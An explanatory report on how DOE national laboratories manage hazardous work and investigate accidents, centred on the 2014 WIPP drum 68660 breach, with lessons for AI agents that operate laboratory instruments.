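# Lessons from national laboratory accident investigations for AI agents controlling physical experiments

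## How DOE laboratories manage hazardous work, and where AI agents now run experiments

The United States Department of Energy (DOE) owns seventeen national laboratories, where scientists work with hazards such as plutonium, high voltage, lasers and reactive chemicals. The laboratories plan hazardous work under a common system called Integrated Safety Management (ISM). After a serious accident, the department investigates and publishes detailed findings. An AI agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools. Agents now work in laboratories, where their tools can include a hotplate, a robot arm or a microscope. An agent that sets the wrong temperature can start a fire, just as a chemist can. DOE's rules, and the record of how they failed, are therefore a reasonable place to look for what an agent would need to run experiments safely.

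### Who owns, runs and oversees a laboratory

Contractors run sixteen of the seventeen DOE national laboratories, and federal staff run the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. DOE owns the contractor-run laboratories, though not always the land they stand on. The contractor may be a university, a company or a partnership formed for that contract; the University of California runs Berkeley Lab, for example. The contractor hires the scientists, writes the local procedures and manages the daily work, and a DOE site office supervises the contractor. At the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the site office belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE.

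Responsibility for safety runs in an unbroken chain, which DOE calls line management, from the Secretary of Energy down to the field office managers. The DOE order *Integrated Safety Management* (2011), which governs the department's own offices, forbids them to pass their responsibility for adequate protection to the contractor. An official may delegate safety tasks to another official but stays fully accountable for the outcome. The rules are stricter for nuclear facilities, where safety authority must be delegated to an individual with the right qualifications and experience, never to a position, and a senior official must review the delegation at least every two years. The order has no provision for delegating this authority to software.

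The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), an independent federal agency, sits outside the chain. Congress created it in 1988 to advise the secretary on public health and safety at DOE's defense nuclear facilities, so its remit does not cover an ordinary chemistry bench elsewhere in the complex. The Board cannot cite DOE for violations. It makes public recommendations, and DOE must respond publicly, as the trade publication Exchange Monitor explains in *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*.

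The Board should have five members, but the departure of its acting chairman in October 2025 left only Patricia Lee, according to *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (Nuclear News, 2025). GAO, the congressional audit office, had warned that a one-member Board would lose the ability to issue recommendations or hold hearings. In January 2026 the Board told Congress that DOE was slow to answer its requests but had not formally refused any. By 10 July it was writing to Congress about requests that DOE had denied (DNFSB, 2026). *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that DOE would not let the Board see its operational databases, the timetables for its most dangerous work, or uncensored versions of senior officials' reports. The Board is therefore unlikely to provide much outside scrutiny of AI agents in defense nuclear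 facilities soon.

### Integrated Safety Management

The Board had more influence in October 1995, when it sent DOE Recommendation 95-2. It asked the department to build safety controls into the planning and execution of work, instead of treating safety as a separate programme run by specialists, and to match the rigour of safety plans to the hazard. DOE accepted, and issued its first policy on a safety management system on 15 October 1996. Although the Board could only advise, its recommendation changed how the whole DOE complex plans work, well beyond the nuclear facilities in the Board's remit.

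The current text is the Department of Energy's *Integrated Safety Management Policy* (2011), which DOE last revised in January 2018. Its centre is a cycle of five core functions:

1. Define the scope of work. Managers turn a mission into tasks, set expectations and priorities, and allocate resources.
2. Analyze the hazards. Someone identifies what could cause harm in those tasks, works out how, and sorts the hazards into categories.
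3. Develop and implement hazard controls. A hazard control is anything that prevents a hazard from causing harm or limits the harm, from a sealed box to a written rule. This step also fixes the "safety envelope", the range of conditions within which the work may proceed.
4. Perform work within controls. The people in charge confirm readiness, and then the work goes ahead.
5. Provide feedback and continuous improvement. Workers and managers gather information on how well the controls did, and use it to plan the next round.

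Suppose, for example, that a chemist wants to purify twenty grams of an organic compound by dissolving it in hot ethanol and letting it crystallize as the liquid cools. To define the scope, she writes down the compound, the amount, the solvent and its volume, the temperature and the room. Her hazard analysis starts with the ethanol, which boils at 78 °C and gives off vapour that can catch fire even at room temperature. A spark from a hotplate could ignite the vapour, a stoppered flask could burst, and liquid heated without stirring can suddenly boil over.

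The controls follow from that list. She works in a fume hood, uses a hotplate that is rated for flammable vapour and has a temperature cut-off, leaves the flask open to a condenser, limits the volume of solvent and wears goggles. Before switching anything on, she checks that the hood is drawing air and that her supervisor has approved the job. She stays within the limits she wrote down while the experiment runs. If the flask still boils over slightly, she notes it and adds a magnetic stirrer to the procedure for the next person to use.

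All of this applies only to the work as she defined it. If she runs out of ethanol and switches to diethyl ether, which boils at about 35 °C, the hazard analysis no longer describes what is on the hotplate, and she has to start the process again. A roughly similar substitution preceded the 2014 breach of a radioactive waste drum from Los Alamos, which the next section covers.

Seven guiding principles accompany the five functions. Line management is directly responsible for protecting workers, the public and the environment. Lines of authority must be clear at every level of the department and its contractors. People must have the experience, knowledge and skills their responsibilities require. Managers must balance safety against programme and operational needs when they allocate resources, and protection must be a priority whenever anyone plans or performs work. Before work begins, someone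 must evaluate the hazards and the parties must agree on a set of safety standards. Controls must fit the particular work and its hazards. The conditions for starting and conducting an operation must be clear and agreed.

The competence principle is hard to apply to AI agents. DOE judges a person's competence from training records, qualifications and years on the job, and none of these obviously applies to a model. The principles on line management and clear roles are easier to apply, because some line manager remains responsible for whatever an agent does.

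The Department of Energy's *A Basic Overview of Integrated Safety Management* (2022) describes an approach graded to the complexity and risk of the work, so the paperwork DOE expects varies by task. A page of notes may be enough for work with ethanol, but plutonium work in a glovebox needs much more documentation, most of it required by regulation.

### Which rules bind the contractor

Contractors do most of the hazardous work, and a clause in their contracts governs how they manage safety, because the ISM order does not apply to them. The clause, section 970.5223-1 of title 48 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), covers integrating environment, safety and health into work planning and execution. It requires a contractor to document its own safety management system and submit it for DOE's approval. DOE directives also bind contractors through their contracts, so if DOE cancels a directive,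 a contractor must still follow it until the contract is changed.

Two regulations apply with the force of law. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Worker Safety and Health Program* (2006), usually cited as 10 CFR 851, requires contractors to keep workplaces free from recognized hazards that could cause death or serious physical harm. Each contractor must write a safety and health programme, and nobody may work at a covered workplace without an approved one. A programme counts as approved if DOE neither accepts nor rejects it within 90 days. DOE can fine an indemnified contractor up to $121,876 for each violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. The regulation defines a worker as an employee of a DOE contractor. An AI agent is not an employee, so the duties stay with the contractor that uses it.

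Nuclear safety has its own regulation, 10 CFR 830, which requires a nuclear facility to have a safety basis, the approved documents that show how to run the facility safely within stated limits. These documents include a documented safety analysis and technical safety requirements. The facility also needs a procedure for unreviewed safety questions, which are changes or discoveries that may fall outside the safety basis and so need DOE's approval. A laboratory that wanted an AI agent to operate equipment inside such a facility would have to ask whether the agent raises an unreviewed safety question.

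### What the deregulation of 2025 and 2026 changed

President Trump's Executive Order 14270 directed DOE to attach expiry dates to many of its regulations, but the nuclear safety rule, 10 CFR 830, has none so far. The Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026) left it out, along with part 820 on enforcement and part 835 on radiation protection, because the government's indemnity for nuclear accidents depends on them. However, DNFSB's *Annual Directives Letter* (2026) noted that a secretarial memorandum of 9 January had approved action to revise part 835, and advised DOE to keep its own experts and the Board involved in such revisions.

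Changes to the worker safety rule have been narrow. The Department of Energy's *Worker Safety and Health Requirements To Support Reform of Nuclear Reactor Testing* (2026) proposed amendments to 10 CFR 851 to speed the approval of advanced reactors. Until the revision takes effect, a variance package from the Department of Energy (2026) would let Office of Nuclear Energy contractors work under the proposed terms, but neither document is aimed at ordinary laboratory bench work.

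The larger change came on 13 August 2026, when DOE announced revised operating directives for its laboratories, plants and sites. It described the old requirements as outdated and duplicative, and promised to maintain rigorous safety and security standards (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations*, 2026). Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) gives about 58 directives revised or cancelled, 34 of them in that laboratory's contract. But Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, the senior opposition members of the two congressional subcommittees that fund DOE, counted 46 revised and four cancelled in a November letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published.

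The ISM policy and order appear to be unchanged and still in force in December 2026. A February 2026 list of DOE standards from DNFSB (2026) included the 2018 version of the policy and the 2017 version of the order. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*, which lists the directives that bind that particle physics laboratory, still contains the ISM order after a sweeping contract change on 18 August. *DOE Corporate Operating Experience Program* (2026), an order dated 5 August, has offices assess their use of past experience as part of their ISM self-assessments. This evidence is indirect, and contracts vary from one laboratory to another.

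DOE's website marks one copy of the policy as archived, which causes some confusion. That copy is the Department of Energy's *DOE P 450.4A, Integrated Safety Management Policy* (2011), the originally approved text, which DOE replaced in 2018. DOE keeps archived directives for historical reference only, according to the Department of Energy's *Directives, Guidance, and Delegations*. Both versions have the same functions and principles. The main difference is in a passage on safety culture. DOE encouraged "a questioning attitude" in 2011, and since 2018 it has also expected an environment in which employees can raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation.

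Reporting requirements were weakened more. The August change to Fermilab's contract removed the order on environment, safety and health reporting and the order on occurrence reporting, which had set out how contractors notify DOE of accidents and other safety events. It also removed the order on differing professional opinions, a formal route for technical staff to dispute a safety decision. The order on accident investigations stayed. Kaptur and Murray object to these removals and have asked DOE's inspector general to examine what safety analysis supported the changes and how far contractors shaped them. Berkeley Lab tells its staff that modernization does not weaken DOE's commitment to integrated safety management, which is right on paper. But the fifth function, feedback, depends on people reporting what went wrong in a form that others can use, and at Fermilab at least, the contract now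 requires less of that than it did in July.

### Agents at the bench

DOE is making these changes while it brings AI into its experimental facilities. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. This DOE-led effort aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Its centrepiece is a platform that connects supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets (Department of Energy, 2025, *The Genesis Mission*). The platform therefore puts agents and instruments on one network. In July 2026 DOE chose 278 projects for the programme, the Exchange Monitor reported. Many uses of AI in science don't involve controlling instruments, so the number of projects is a poor guide to how many agents will run experiments.

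An AI X-ray scientist developed with SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory, a DOE laboratory in California, is an example of where this is heading. Visiting research teams get only a short time on SLAC's X-ray beams, so a system that can quickly choose the next measurement is appealing. It would also work near hazards that DOE's rules already cover, especially radiation.

An agent operates any instrument in a loop. It forms a plan from its goal and what it knows so far, then turns the next step into a command, such as a new temperature for a hotplate. The instrument carries out the command and a sensor returns a measurement. The agent interprets the measurement, revises the plan and issues the next command. A self-driving laboratory is automated equipment on which software chooses, runs and analyses successive experiments in this way. Many such laboratories use an optimization program rather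 than an AI agent. The program picks each experiment from a fixed set of options, say a temperature between 20 and 80 °C and one of four solvents, so someone can check the whole set for hazards beforehand. An agent built on a language model can write new code, call any tool within its reach and propose steps that nobody listed.

Until recently, connecting an agent to a room full of instruments was slow because each device has its own programming interface and specialists had to build every link by hand. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification meant to remove that obstacle. Anthropic had begun the work with the Janelia Research Campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. The company says the standard cuts integration work from weeks or months to hours or minutes, and it plans to make the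 standard open source after the preview.

The standard relies on a driver, which is software that translates between a computer and a device. Every driver uses the same small set of commands, including "read" to fetch a value, such as the current temperature, and "write" to set one. The driver also makes the device discoverable on a network in a standard format, so an agent can find it without a custom translator.

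An experienced technician knows much about a device that its commands don't convey, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver therefore has tags where the user can record such facts in plain language, either directly or by answering an agent's questions about the setup. The driver uses the tags to produce a reference file that covers what the device can measure, what an operator can adjust and what safety limits will be enforced. After reading the file, the agent can operate a device it has never used before through a command line, code, or the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools.

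For the chemist's hotplate, the reference file might give a maximum temperature of 90 °C, which may be more help than a paper manual on a busy day. But the file describes only the hotplate, so the limit is the same whether the flask holds ethanol or ether. The tags are also only as good as the knowledge of whoever filled them in. And the standard works only with devices that have a programming interface, so it doesn't cover a hand-operated valve or a bottle of solvent left beside the hotplate. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude learned about the physical world from text and images and that its spatial and physical reasoning still needs expert oversight. In one early trial, researchers had to explain to it that errors came from foaming samples, not a software bug.

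An agent can use these commands in two ways. It can act live, reasoning between steps as it reads the temperature and decides what to write next. It can also write a fixed script that the devices carry out without further reasoning from the agent. According to Anthropic, an agent can use a script when a task runs long or when the devices have to work faster than it can reason. Anthropic also describes Claude switching from live control to a script during one job. Claude adjusted a laser, looked through a camera to see where the beam had gone, and tried again until it understood the pattern. Then it wrote a deterministic script that aligned the laser in one command.

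This distinction is important for safety. A fixed script resembles a written procedure. A chemist can read it before it runs, test it with water in place of solvent, and expect the same sequence of commands next time. However, the script will continue through a boil-over unless its author included a check for one. A live agent is closer to a worker. It may notice the boil-over and turn down the heat, but nobody can review its next command in advance because the agent hasn't generated it yet. The laser job combined the two, and a reviewer who saw only the finished script would have missed the agent's experiments with the beam.

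A live agent also disrupts the order of the ISM cycle. The chemist defined her task and analysed its hazards once, then worked within the limits she had set. An agent in a self-driving laboratory picks its next experiment after every measurement, so it redefines the scope of work each time, possibly every few minutes. This is not a problem if the original hazard analysis covered everything the agent might choose. If it covered only the first experiment, then by the tenth the agent may be doing work whose hazards nobody has analysed.

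## The 2014 waste drum breach and how investigators assign causes

On the night of 14 February 2014, a drum of radioactive waste from Los Alamos National Laboratory burst open 2,150 feet underground at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a repository in a New Mexico salt formation where DOE buries plutonium-contaminated waste from nuclear weapons work. A crew at Los Alamos had mixed the waste in the drum, number 68660, with a cat litter made of wheat, although specialists had called for a mineral one. The crew was following its written procedure, and the drum passed every check on its way to the repository. An AI agent that works from written procedures could fail in the same way.

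### From the hold to the breach

Most of what the public knows about the drum's history comes from a DOE Accident Investigation Board that worked at both WIPP and Los Alamos. DOE released the board's second and final report on 16 April 2015 (Department of Energy, *DOE Issues WIPP Radiological Release Phase II Investigation Report*, 2015).

The waste was a by-product of purifying plutonium with nitric acid. Evaporating the spent acid left damp nitrate salts, which the laboratory sealed in drums, many of them in the 1980s. WIPP does not accept free liquid or ignitable waste, so crews had to reopen the old drums, soak up the liquid and make the salts safe before shipping them. The crews also had a deadline because, after a wildfire came near the site in 2011, DOE had agreed with New Mexico to remove 3,706 cubic metres of above-ground waste by the end of June 2014.

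In March 2012 a hold over an absorbent called WasteLock 770 interrupted the work on nitrate salts. WasteLock 770 is a superabsorbent polymer, similar to the material in disposable nappies. It is organic, meaning that it consists of carbon compounds, most of which can burn, and nitrate salts make other things burn more fiercely.

Specialists in difficult waste at the laboratory's Carlsbad office worked out an alternative in a technical paper that May. They used burn tests from New Mexico Tech to calculate how much zeolite clay to add to the salts so that the mixture would no longer count as an oxidizer. Zeolite is a porous mineral of aluminium, silicon and oxygen, sold as cat litter. It holds liquid and cannot burn.

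Los Alamos then revised the procedure that crews followed at the glovebox, a sealed cabinet with gloves built into its wall. The revision, which took effect that summer, dropped the word "clay" and required an "organic" absorbent, with at least one and a half parts of absorbent for each part of waste. A high ratio of zeolite makes the mixture safer by diluting the salts, but the same ratio of organic absorbent guarantees plenty of fuel.

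The laboratory bought Swheat Scoop, an all-wheat cat litter that met the written requirement. The Associated Press reported in 2014 that crews packed it into more than 500 drums.

Operators treating nitrate salts saw foam and orange smoke in the glovebox. According to the board, supervisors told them to wait until the foam and smoke subsided and then continue. Nitric acid gives off nitrogen dioxide, an orange-brown gas, when it reacts with organic material, so the smoke probably meant that the salts or the acid had already begun to react with something in the mixture.

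In early December 2013 a crew opened an old drum, S855793, and divided its contents between two new ones. The old drum contained acidic liquid, which the crew neutralized with triethanolamine, an organic base, and soaked up with Swheat. Of the two new drums, only 68660 later breached.

The Central Characterization Program, which certifies waste for WIPP, approved drum 68660 for disposal. Workers placed it in Room 7 of Panel 7 at the repository at the end of January 2014. On 5 February, a salt-hauling truck caught fire elsewhere underground, and the Department of Energy suspended waste handling. Nine days later, at about 11:14 p.m., an underground monitor detected airborne radioactivity. The department's *Accident Investigations of the February 14, 2014, Radiological Release* (2015) reports that 21 people tested positive for low levels of internal contamination. A small amount of plutonium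 and americium escaped to the surface through the ventilation system.

### Why the drum heated up

A fuel mixed with an oxidizer can burn inside a closed container because the oxidizer can supply the oxygen that an ordinary fire takes from the air. Nitrate salts are oxidizers because each nitrate unit carries three oxygen atoms. Gunpowder works this way, with potassium nitrate as the oxidizer and charcoal and sulphur as the fuel. In drum 68660, the wheat was the main fuel, and the triethanolamine added more.

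If sodium nitrate stands for the mixed salts and starch for the wheat, the complete reaction would be:

5 C₆H₁₀O₅ + 24 NaNO₃ → 12 Na₂CO₃ + 18 CO₂ + 12 N₂ + 25 H₂O

Both starting materials are solids, but the carbon dioxide, nitrogen and steam on the right are gases. Less than 3 kilograms of starch and nitrate would produce about 1,700 litres of gas at 100 °C and normal pressure, roughly eight times the volume of a 55-gallon drum. The real mixture also contained several metals and leftover acid, and it would not have reacted completely. Even so, a small part of the contents could have produced far more gas than the drum could hold.

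The mixture needed no spark because nitrates and wheat give off a little heat even at room temperature, where they react very slowly. Whether that heat matters depends on how quickly it can escape. As a rule of thumb, a reaction doubles in speed with every 10 °C of warming, while heat loss grows only in proportion to the temperature difference between the drum and its surroundings. If the surroundings are at 25 °C and the drum warms from 30 °C to 80 °C, the reaction produces about 32 times as much heat, but the temperature difference rises from 5 to 55 degrees, so the drum loses only 11 times as much. At some point the reaction produces heat faster than the drum can lose it, and the drum keeps getting hotter, which speeds up the reaction further. Chemists call this thermal runaway.

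The size of the container also matters. Packed solids conduct heat poorly, so the middle of a full drum can stay warm when a spoonful of the same mixture would cool to room temperature. A small bench test could therefore look safe, and a self-driving laboratory that tries a mixture in milligrams before scaling it up could miss the hazard.

Using an inorganic absorbent such as zeolite would have changed the outcome. *Cookoff Modeling of a WIPP waste drum (68660)*, a computer study of the drum's approximate contents, found that the overall reaction would then have absorbed heat.

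### What the technical team added

The board was looking mainly for management failures, so DOE set up a separate Technical Assessment Team to work out the chemistry. Savannah River National Laboratory led the team, which included scientists from several other DOE laboratories. The team reported in March 2015, three weeks before the board. DOE's *Investigation of Incident at Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2015) summarizes the team's findings.

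The team first had to show that drum 68660 was the source. Images of the room showed no other breached drum, and the mix of uranium, plutonium and americium isotopes in samples matched the drum's recorded contents. The team also simulated a release from the drum's position, and the predicted damage matched the damage in the images, including 17 disintegrated sacks of magnesium oxide that had been on top of the waste.

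It then tested whether something outside the drum had set off the reaction. Possible triggers included a pulse of heat, weaker ventilation after the truck fire, and a reaction between water and the magnesium oxide. Neither models nor experiments supported any of them. In the laboratory, however, various combinations of nitrate salt, Swheat, nitric acid and oxalate heated themselves at temperatures below 100 °C. A model of thermal runaway was also consistent with the 70 days between packing and breach.

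These experiments make the internal explanation convincing, though the team could not determine the cause with absolute certainty. Investigators could examine the breached drum only with remote equipment and could not take a new inventory of its contents. Los Alamos also had not fully documented how the crew had treated the waste, which was an avoidable gap. An AI agent could record every command it sends, but an entry such as "absorbent added" would be little help without the product's name.

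It is also unclear what started the heating and why only this drum breached. A presentation from Los Alamos National Laboratory suggests slow chemical reactions or microbial growth as the first source of heat. It also lists lead nitrate and a bismuth-lined glovebox glove in the waste as possible contributors, although later chemical work found that the glove took no part in the reactions.

A 2022 review from Savannah River National Laboratory offers another explanation, a restricted vent. Waste drums have vents to let gas escape, and in the review's calibrated model, a restricted vent could have let pressure build up and led to the runaway. This supports the hypothesis that the contents of drum 68660 were not fundamentally different from those of the other drums packed the same way. If so, several hundred drums contained much the same hazard without breaching, so their safe storage was poor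 evidence that the mixture was safe. An agent that learned only from outcomes would have had hundreds of reassuring results before February 2014.

### How DOE assigns causes

A Department of Energy (DOE) accident board gathers facts, works out why the accident happened and whether it was preventable, and recommends ways to prevent a recurrence. In slides on the WIPP investigation, DOE adds that the process is "not intended to affix blame". This is because if a board stops at the person who wrote the wrong word, DOE can discipline that person and still have a procedure system that fails to catch the next such error.

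The board sorted its findings into four kinds of cause. Staffo, who managed DOE's accident investigation programme, gives the direct and root causes in *Radiological Release Accident Investigations at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant*.

| Kind of cause | Meaning | Finding on drum 68660 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | The immediate event or condition that produced the accident | Incompatible materials reacted and gave off heat, which led to thermal runaway and burst the drum |
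| Local root cause | The failing whose correction would prevent this particular accident from recurring | The Los Alamos contractor failed to understand and carry out its hazardous waste permit and the controls that DOE's Carlsbad office had directed |
| Systemic root cause | The failing whose correction would prevent a wider class of accidents | DOE's Los Alamos Field Office and its National Transuranic Program failed to ensure that the laboratory had adequate repackaging and treatment procedures |
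| Contributing cause | A condition that made the accident likelier or worse but would not have caused it alone | Twelve findings, including poor control of changes to procedures |

The event that investigators name as the direct cause depends on how far back they can trace what happened. Nobody could enter the underground at first, so DOE split the investigation into two phases. In its Phase 1 report of April 2014, the board named the breach of at least one container as the direct cause of the release. It did not know whether a reaction had burst the container or a piece of the roof had fallen on it. On 30 April, inspectors found signs of fire, and the board brought in a fire forensics team. In Phase 2, the board had to explain the breach itself, and it named a chemical reaction inside the drum as the direct cause.

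Choosing a root cause takes more judgment. The board looked for failings that had allowed the wheat litter in and could allow something else in later, and it found them in the contractor's management and in DOE's own offices. It could have chosen the litter itself as the root cause, because with zeolite the drum would probably have stayed intact, but replacing the litter would have fixed only one waste stream.

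However, a broad root cause, such as managers failing to ensure adequate procedures, would fit almost any accident, so it's hard to imagine evidence that would refute it. It also gives managers little idea of what to change. The more specific findings are more useful for deciding what to change, and investigators reach them by two main methods.

In **barrier analysis**, investigators identify a hazard and what it could harm, called the target. They list every barrier that should have kept the two apart, then ask whether each was present, how it performed and why it failed. For the drum, the hazard is the energy in the nitrate salts, and the targets are workers and the public. The barriers include the choice of an inert absorbent, procedure review, waste certification and the repository's ventilation filters.

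**Change analysis** compares the accident with a similar situation without an accident. Investigators list every difference, however minor it looks, and ask whether it contributed. The natural comparison here is the treatment that specialists had planned. In its own assessment, Los Alamos National Laboratory lists two differences from that plan, the use of a wheat-based litter instead of zeolite and the introduction of organic neutralizers.

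This method depends on choosing a sound baseline. Someone who compared Swheat with WasteLock 770 would have seen that one organic absorbent had replaced another, and might have concluded that nothing important had changed. An agent that checks a proposed step against the previous run could make the same mistake, because the previous run may also have been unsafe.

The board uses the causes it identifies to develop **judgments of need**, which are the management controls and safety measures it considers necessary to prevent a recurrence or make one less severe. The board specifies what an organization needs to achieve, and the organization designs the remedy. In this case, one need was for the Los Alamos contractor to fix how it wrote, reviewed and changed procedures.

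Some of the lessons took years to become rules. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2024) told the Secretary of Energy that a 2021 DOE standard had introduced a requirement for sites that generate this kind of waste to evaluate whether the chemicals in it are compatible. The Board attributed the requirement to lessons from the 2014 WIPP accident.

### The reviews that could have caught the error

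Most of the twelve contributing causes fall into four groups: how Los Alamos wrote procedures, analysed hazards and trained workers; its safety culture, including the response to the foam and smoke; the records that the certifiers relied on; and the contractors' oversight of themselves and DOE's oversight of the contractors. Together they describe a series of reviews, each an opportunity to stop the drum.

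The best chance to catch the error came in 2012, when Los Alamos revised the glovebox procedure. A chemist who read "organic absorbent" in a procedure for nitrate salts should have objected at once, and anyone who compared the draft with the May paper would have seen the conflict. The board found that the contractor's process for developing, reviewing and changing procedures was ineffective. DOE's inspector general had similarly concluded in September 2014 that the laboratory had approved a procedure that did not follow the department's technical guidance, and had not ensured that changes were properly reviewed. The separate nuclear safety review did not stop the change either.

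After that, the mistake became harder to see. A buyer who checked the order for Swheat against the procedure would have found that they matched, and a supervisor who watched the crew add it to a drum would have seen them following the procedure. Neither check would have shown that the procedure itself was wrong.

Los Alamos had another chance to catch the problem, one that did not depend on the paperwork, when operators saw the waste foaming and smoking and told their supervisors. The supervisors could have called a chemist, but they treated the reaction as a delay. This is perhaps the most frustrating part of the record, because the crew had reported direct evidence of the hazard.

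The certifiers had less information. WIPP relies heavily on "acceptable knowledge", a documented account of where waste came from and what has happened to it since, so that workers don't have to open and sample every radioactive drum. The board found that the account for the nitrate salts did not adequately describe their repackaging. The certifiers also X-rayed drums to look for liquids and forbidden objects such as pressurized cans. The drum could still pass because nobody was testing whether its absorbent would burn, which an X-ray is poorly suited to show.

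Federal staff formed the last layer. The Los Alamos Field Office oversaw the laboratory, and the Carlsbad Field Office, home of the National Transuranic Program, oversaw the certification of waste for WIPP. The board identified the offices' failure as the systemic root cause because they were responsible for ensuring that requirements in permits and acceptance criteria made it into the procedures crews used. The Carlsbad office was especially well placed to notice the problem because the controls on nitrate salts were its own.

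The many reviews at Los Alamos were far from independent. The purchase, the packing and much of the certification relied on the same procedure or on records that followed from it, so once the procedure contained the wrong word, they were likely to all miss the error. By comparison, if five independent reviews each had a one in ten chance of missing an error, all five would miss it only once in 100,000 times.

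A laboratory could easily build the same weakness into a system of AI agents. Suppose one model writes a procedure, a second checks it, a third orders the materials and a fourth watches the robot. If all four work from the same document, the last three may catch few of its errors. A better arrangement would give one reviewer the substance's chemical data and the original technical paper and ask what could react, without showing it the procedure's conclusion that the mixture is safe.

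### Was it a typing error?

Many retellings reduce the accident to a single mistake. *One deep underground dump, one dud*, an article from the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE International, attributes WIPP's undoing to "a typo and kitty litter". Physics World attributed the accident to the wrong brand of litter. An early broadcast report from WUSF (2014) described a decision to switch from clay to organic litter and included a scientist's aside about "trying to be green". In another version, someone in a meeting heard "inorganic" as "an organic".

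The documents show that the May 2012 paper called for zeolite clay, the revised procedure required an organic absorbent, and the laboratory bought wheat litter, but they do not establish why the word changed. In 2014 the *Santa Fe New Mexican* published an e-mail, circulated among waste staff after the accident, that described a typing error as the "general consensus". The e-mail is evidence of what colleagues believed. The mishearing is plausible because the two phrases sound almost the same, but that account rests on recollection and retelling.

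A one-word slip also doesn't explain why "clay" was dropped. It could turn "inorganic" into "organic", but the procedure would then have called for an organic clay, and a buyer might well have asked what that was. The slip doesn't explain the organic neutralizers either. These probably mattered less than the wheat, since some of the mixtures that self-heated in the technical team's experiments contained no triethanolamine, but the team still counted the neutralizers among the incompatible contents.

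The absorbent WasteLock 770 is organic, and Los Alamos had used it with nitrate salts before the faulty revision. Of 60 treated drums that later remained at the laboratory, 56 contained Swheat and four contained WasteLock 770, and all 60 needed further treatment because they could ignite. The crew therefore had not always used clay before the revision, contrary to the popular account that blames a mistyped word. People used to an organic absorbent may not have found the word "organic" odd, and whoever wrote it may have been describing familiar practice. This is speculation, but it fits the record at least as well as a typing error does.

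The hold of March 2012 makes the failure look worse, because it shows that some Los Alamos staff had recognized that an organic absorbent could be dangerous with nitrate salts. They had also worked out a remedy, but it never made it into the procedure. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Options Assessment Report* calls the use of Swheat "the critical processing decision" that led to the drum's failure, and so treats it as a choice about how to process waste, regardless of any typing error.

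The board's root causes address how the word stayed in the procedure for more than a year while crews packed hundreds of drums. A slip can't explain that longer failure, though it may well explain how the word got there.

The same reasoning would apply if an AI agent had drafted the procedure. Language models sometimes drop a qualifier or replace a word with its opposite, and a laboratory that uses one should expect this. Under DOE's method, the direct cause would still be the reaction in the drum. The model's error would be one event in the sequence, and the board would ask why the laboratory had let unreviewed text control a chemical process. A finding of "AI error", like a finding of "typo", would be of little use, because the laboratory might replace the model and keep the review process that had failed.

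### Closure, cost and settlement

DOE did not resume waste disposal at WIPP until January 2017, nearly three years after the accident. GAO reported in 2016 that DOE had first expected the restart to cost $242 million, but had exceeded that estimate by about $64 million and fallen about nine months behind schedule. Those figures exclude a new ventilation system and exhaust shaft, which DOE then expected to cost between $270 million and $398 million. Some of that work would have been useful without the accident, so the accident's cost can't be given as a single figure.

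New Mexico sought $54 million in fines from DOE and the contractors that ran WIPP and Los Alamos. The parties were still negotiating when the technical team issued its report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mix of cat litter, salts blamed for accident*. In January 2016 they settled for about $74 million, most of it for projects in the state such as road repairs and water infrastructure.

The remaining drums took longer to deal with. In May 2014 New Mexico officials counted 368 at WIPP, 57 still at Los Alamos and more than 100 in storage in West Texas, according to the Associated Press. Los Alamos had to open the drums it still held and treat the waste again. Department of Energy records show that it began this work in May 2017 and mixed in zeolite.

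## Hazard analysis: finding out what could go wrong before an agent starts

The crew had a procedure for drum 68660, but the people who approved it had evidently not worked out how wheat would react with nitrate salts. Hazard analysis is meant to catch such problems by setting out systematically, before work starts, what could cause harm and how. In the ISM cycle it comes between defining the work and choosing the controls, so a hazard that the analysis misses usually gets no control.

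A hazard analysis identifies what could go wrong, and it is different from a risk estimate or a list of rules. A risk estimate gives the likelihood and severity of an accident, but only for hazards that someone has already found. For drum 68660, an estimate based on the hundreds of similar drums that had not burst would have been reassuringly low.

Safety rules can miss hazards because they leave out the reasons behind them. "Never heat ethanol in a stoppered flask" is a good rule, but it omits that vapour builds up pressure in a closed vessel. A chemist who knows this can see that a blocked condenser is as dangerous as a stopper. A developer can easily paste a page of safety rules into an agent's instructions, but the agent may follow every rule and still do something dangerous that their author never thought of.

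### Job hazard analysis, HAZOP and STPA

A job hazard analysis is the simplest method. Someone breaks the job into steps, asks what could go wrong at each one, and writes a control beside each answer. For the chemist who purifies a compound with hot ethanol, the steps might be weighing the solid, adding the solvent, heating, cooling and filtering. Beside "heating" she would write the hazard, flammable vapour, and the control, the rated hotplate. The result often fits on a page, and the person who does the job can write it. But the analysis follows the planned steps, so it is weak at finding hazards that arise when the work departs from the plan. An agent that chooses each step after seeing the previous result has no fixed list of steps to analyse.

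In a what-if review, a few people who know the process ask about possible departures from the plan, such as "What if the stirrer stops?" or "What if the supplier sends ether?" For each question, they record the likely consequence, the safeguards already in place and any others that are needed. The review is quick, but it depends on somebody thinking of the right questions.

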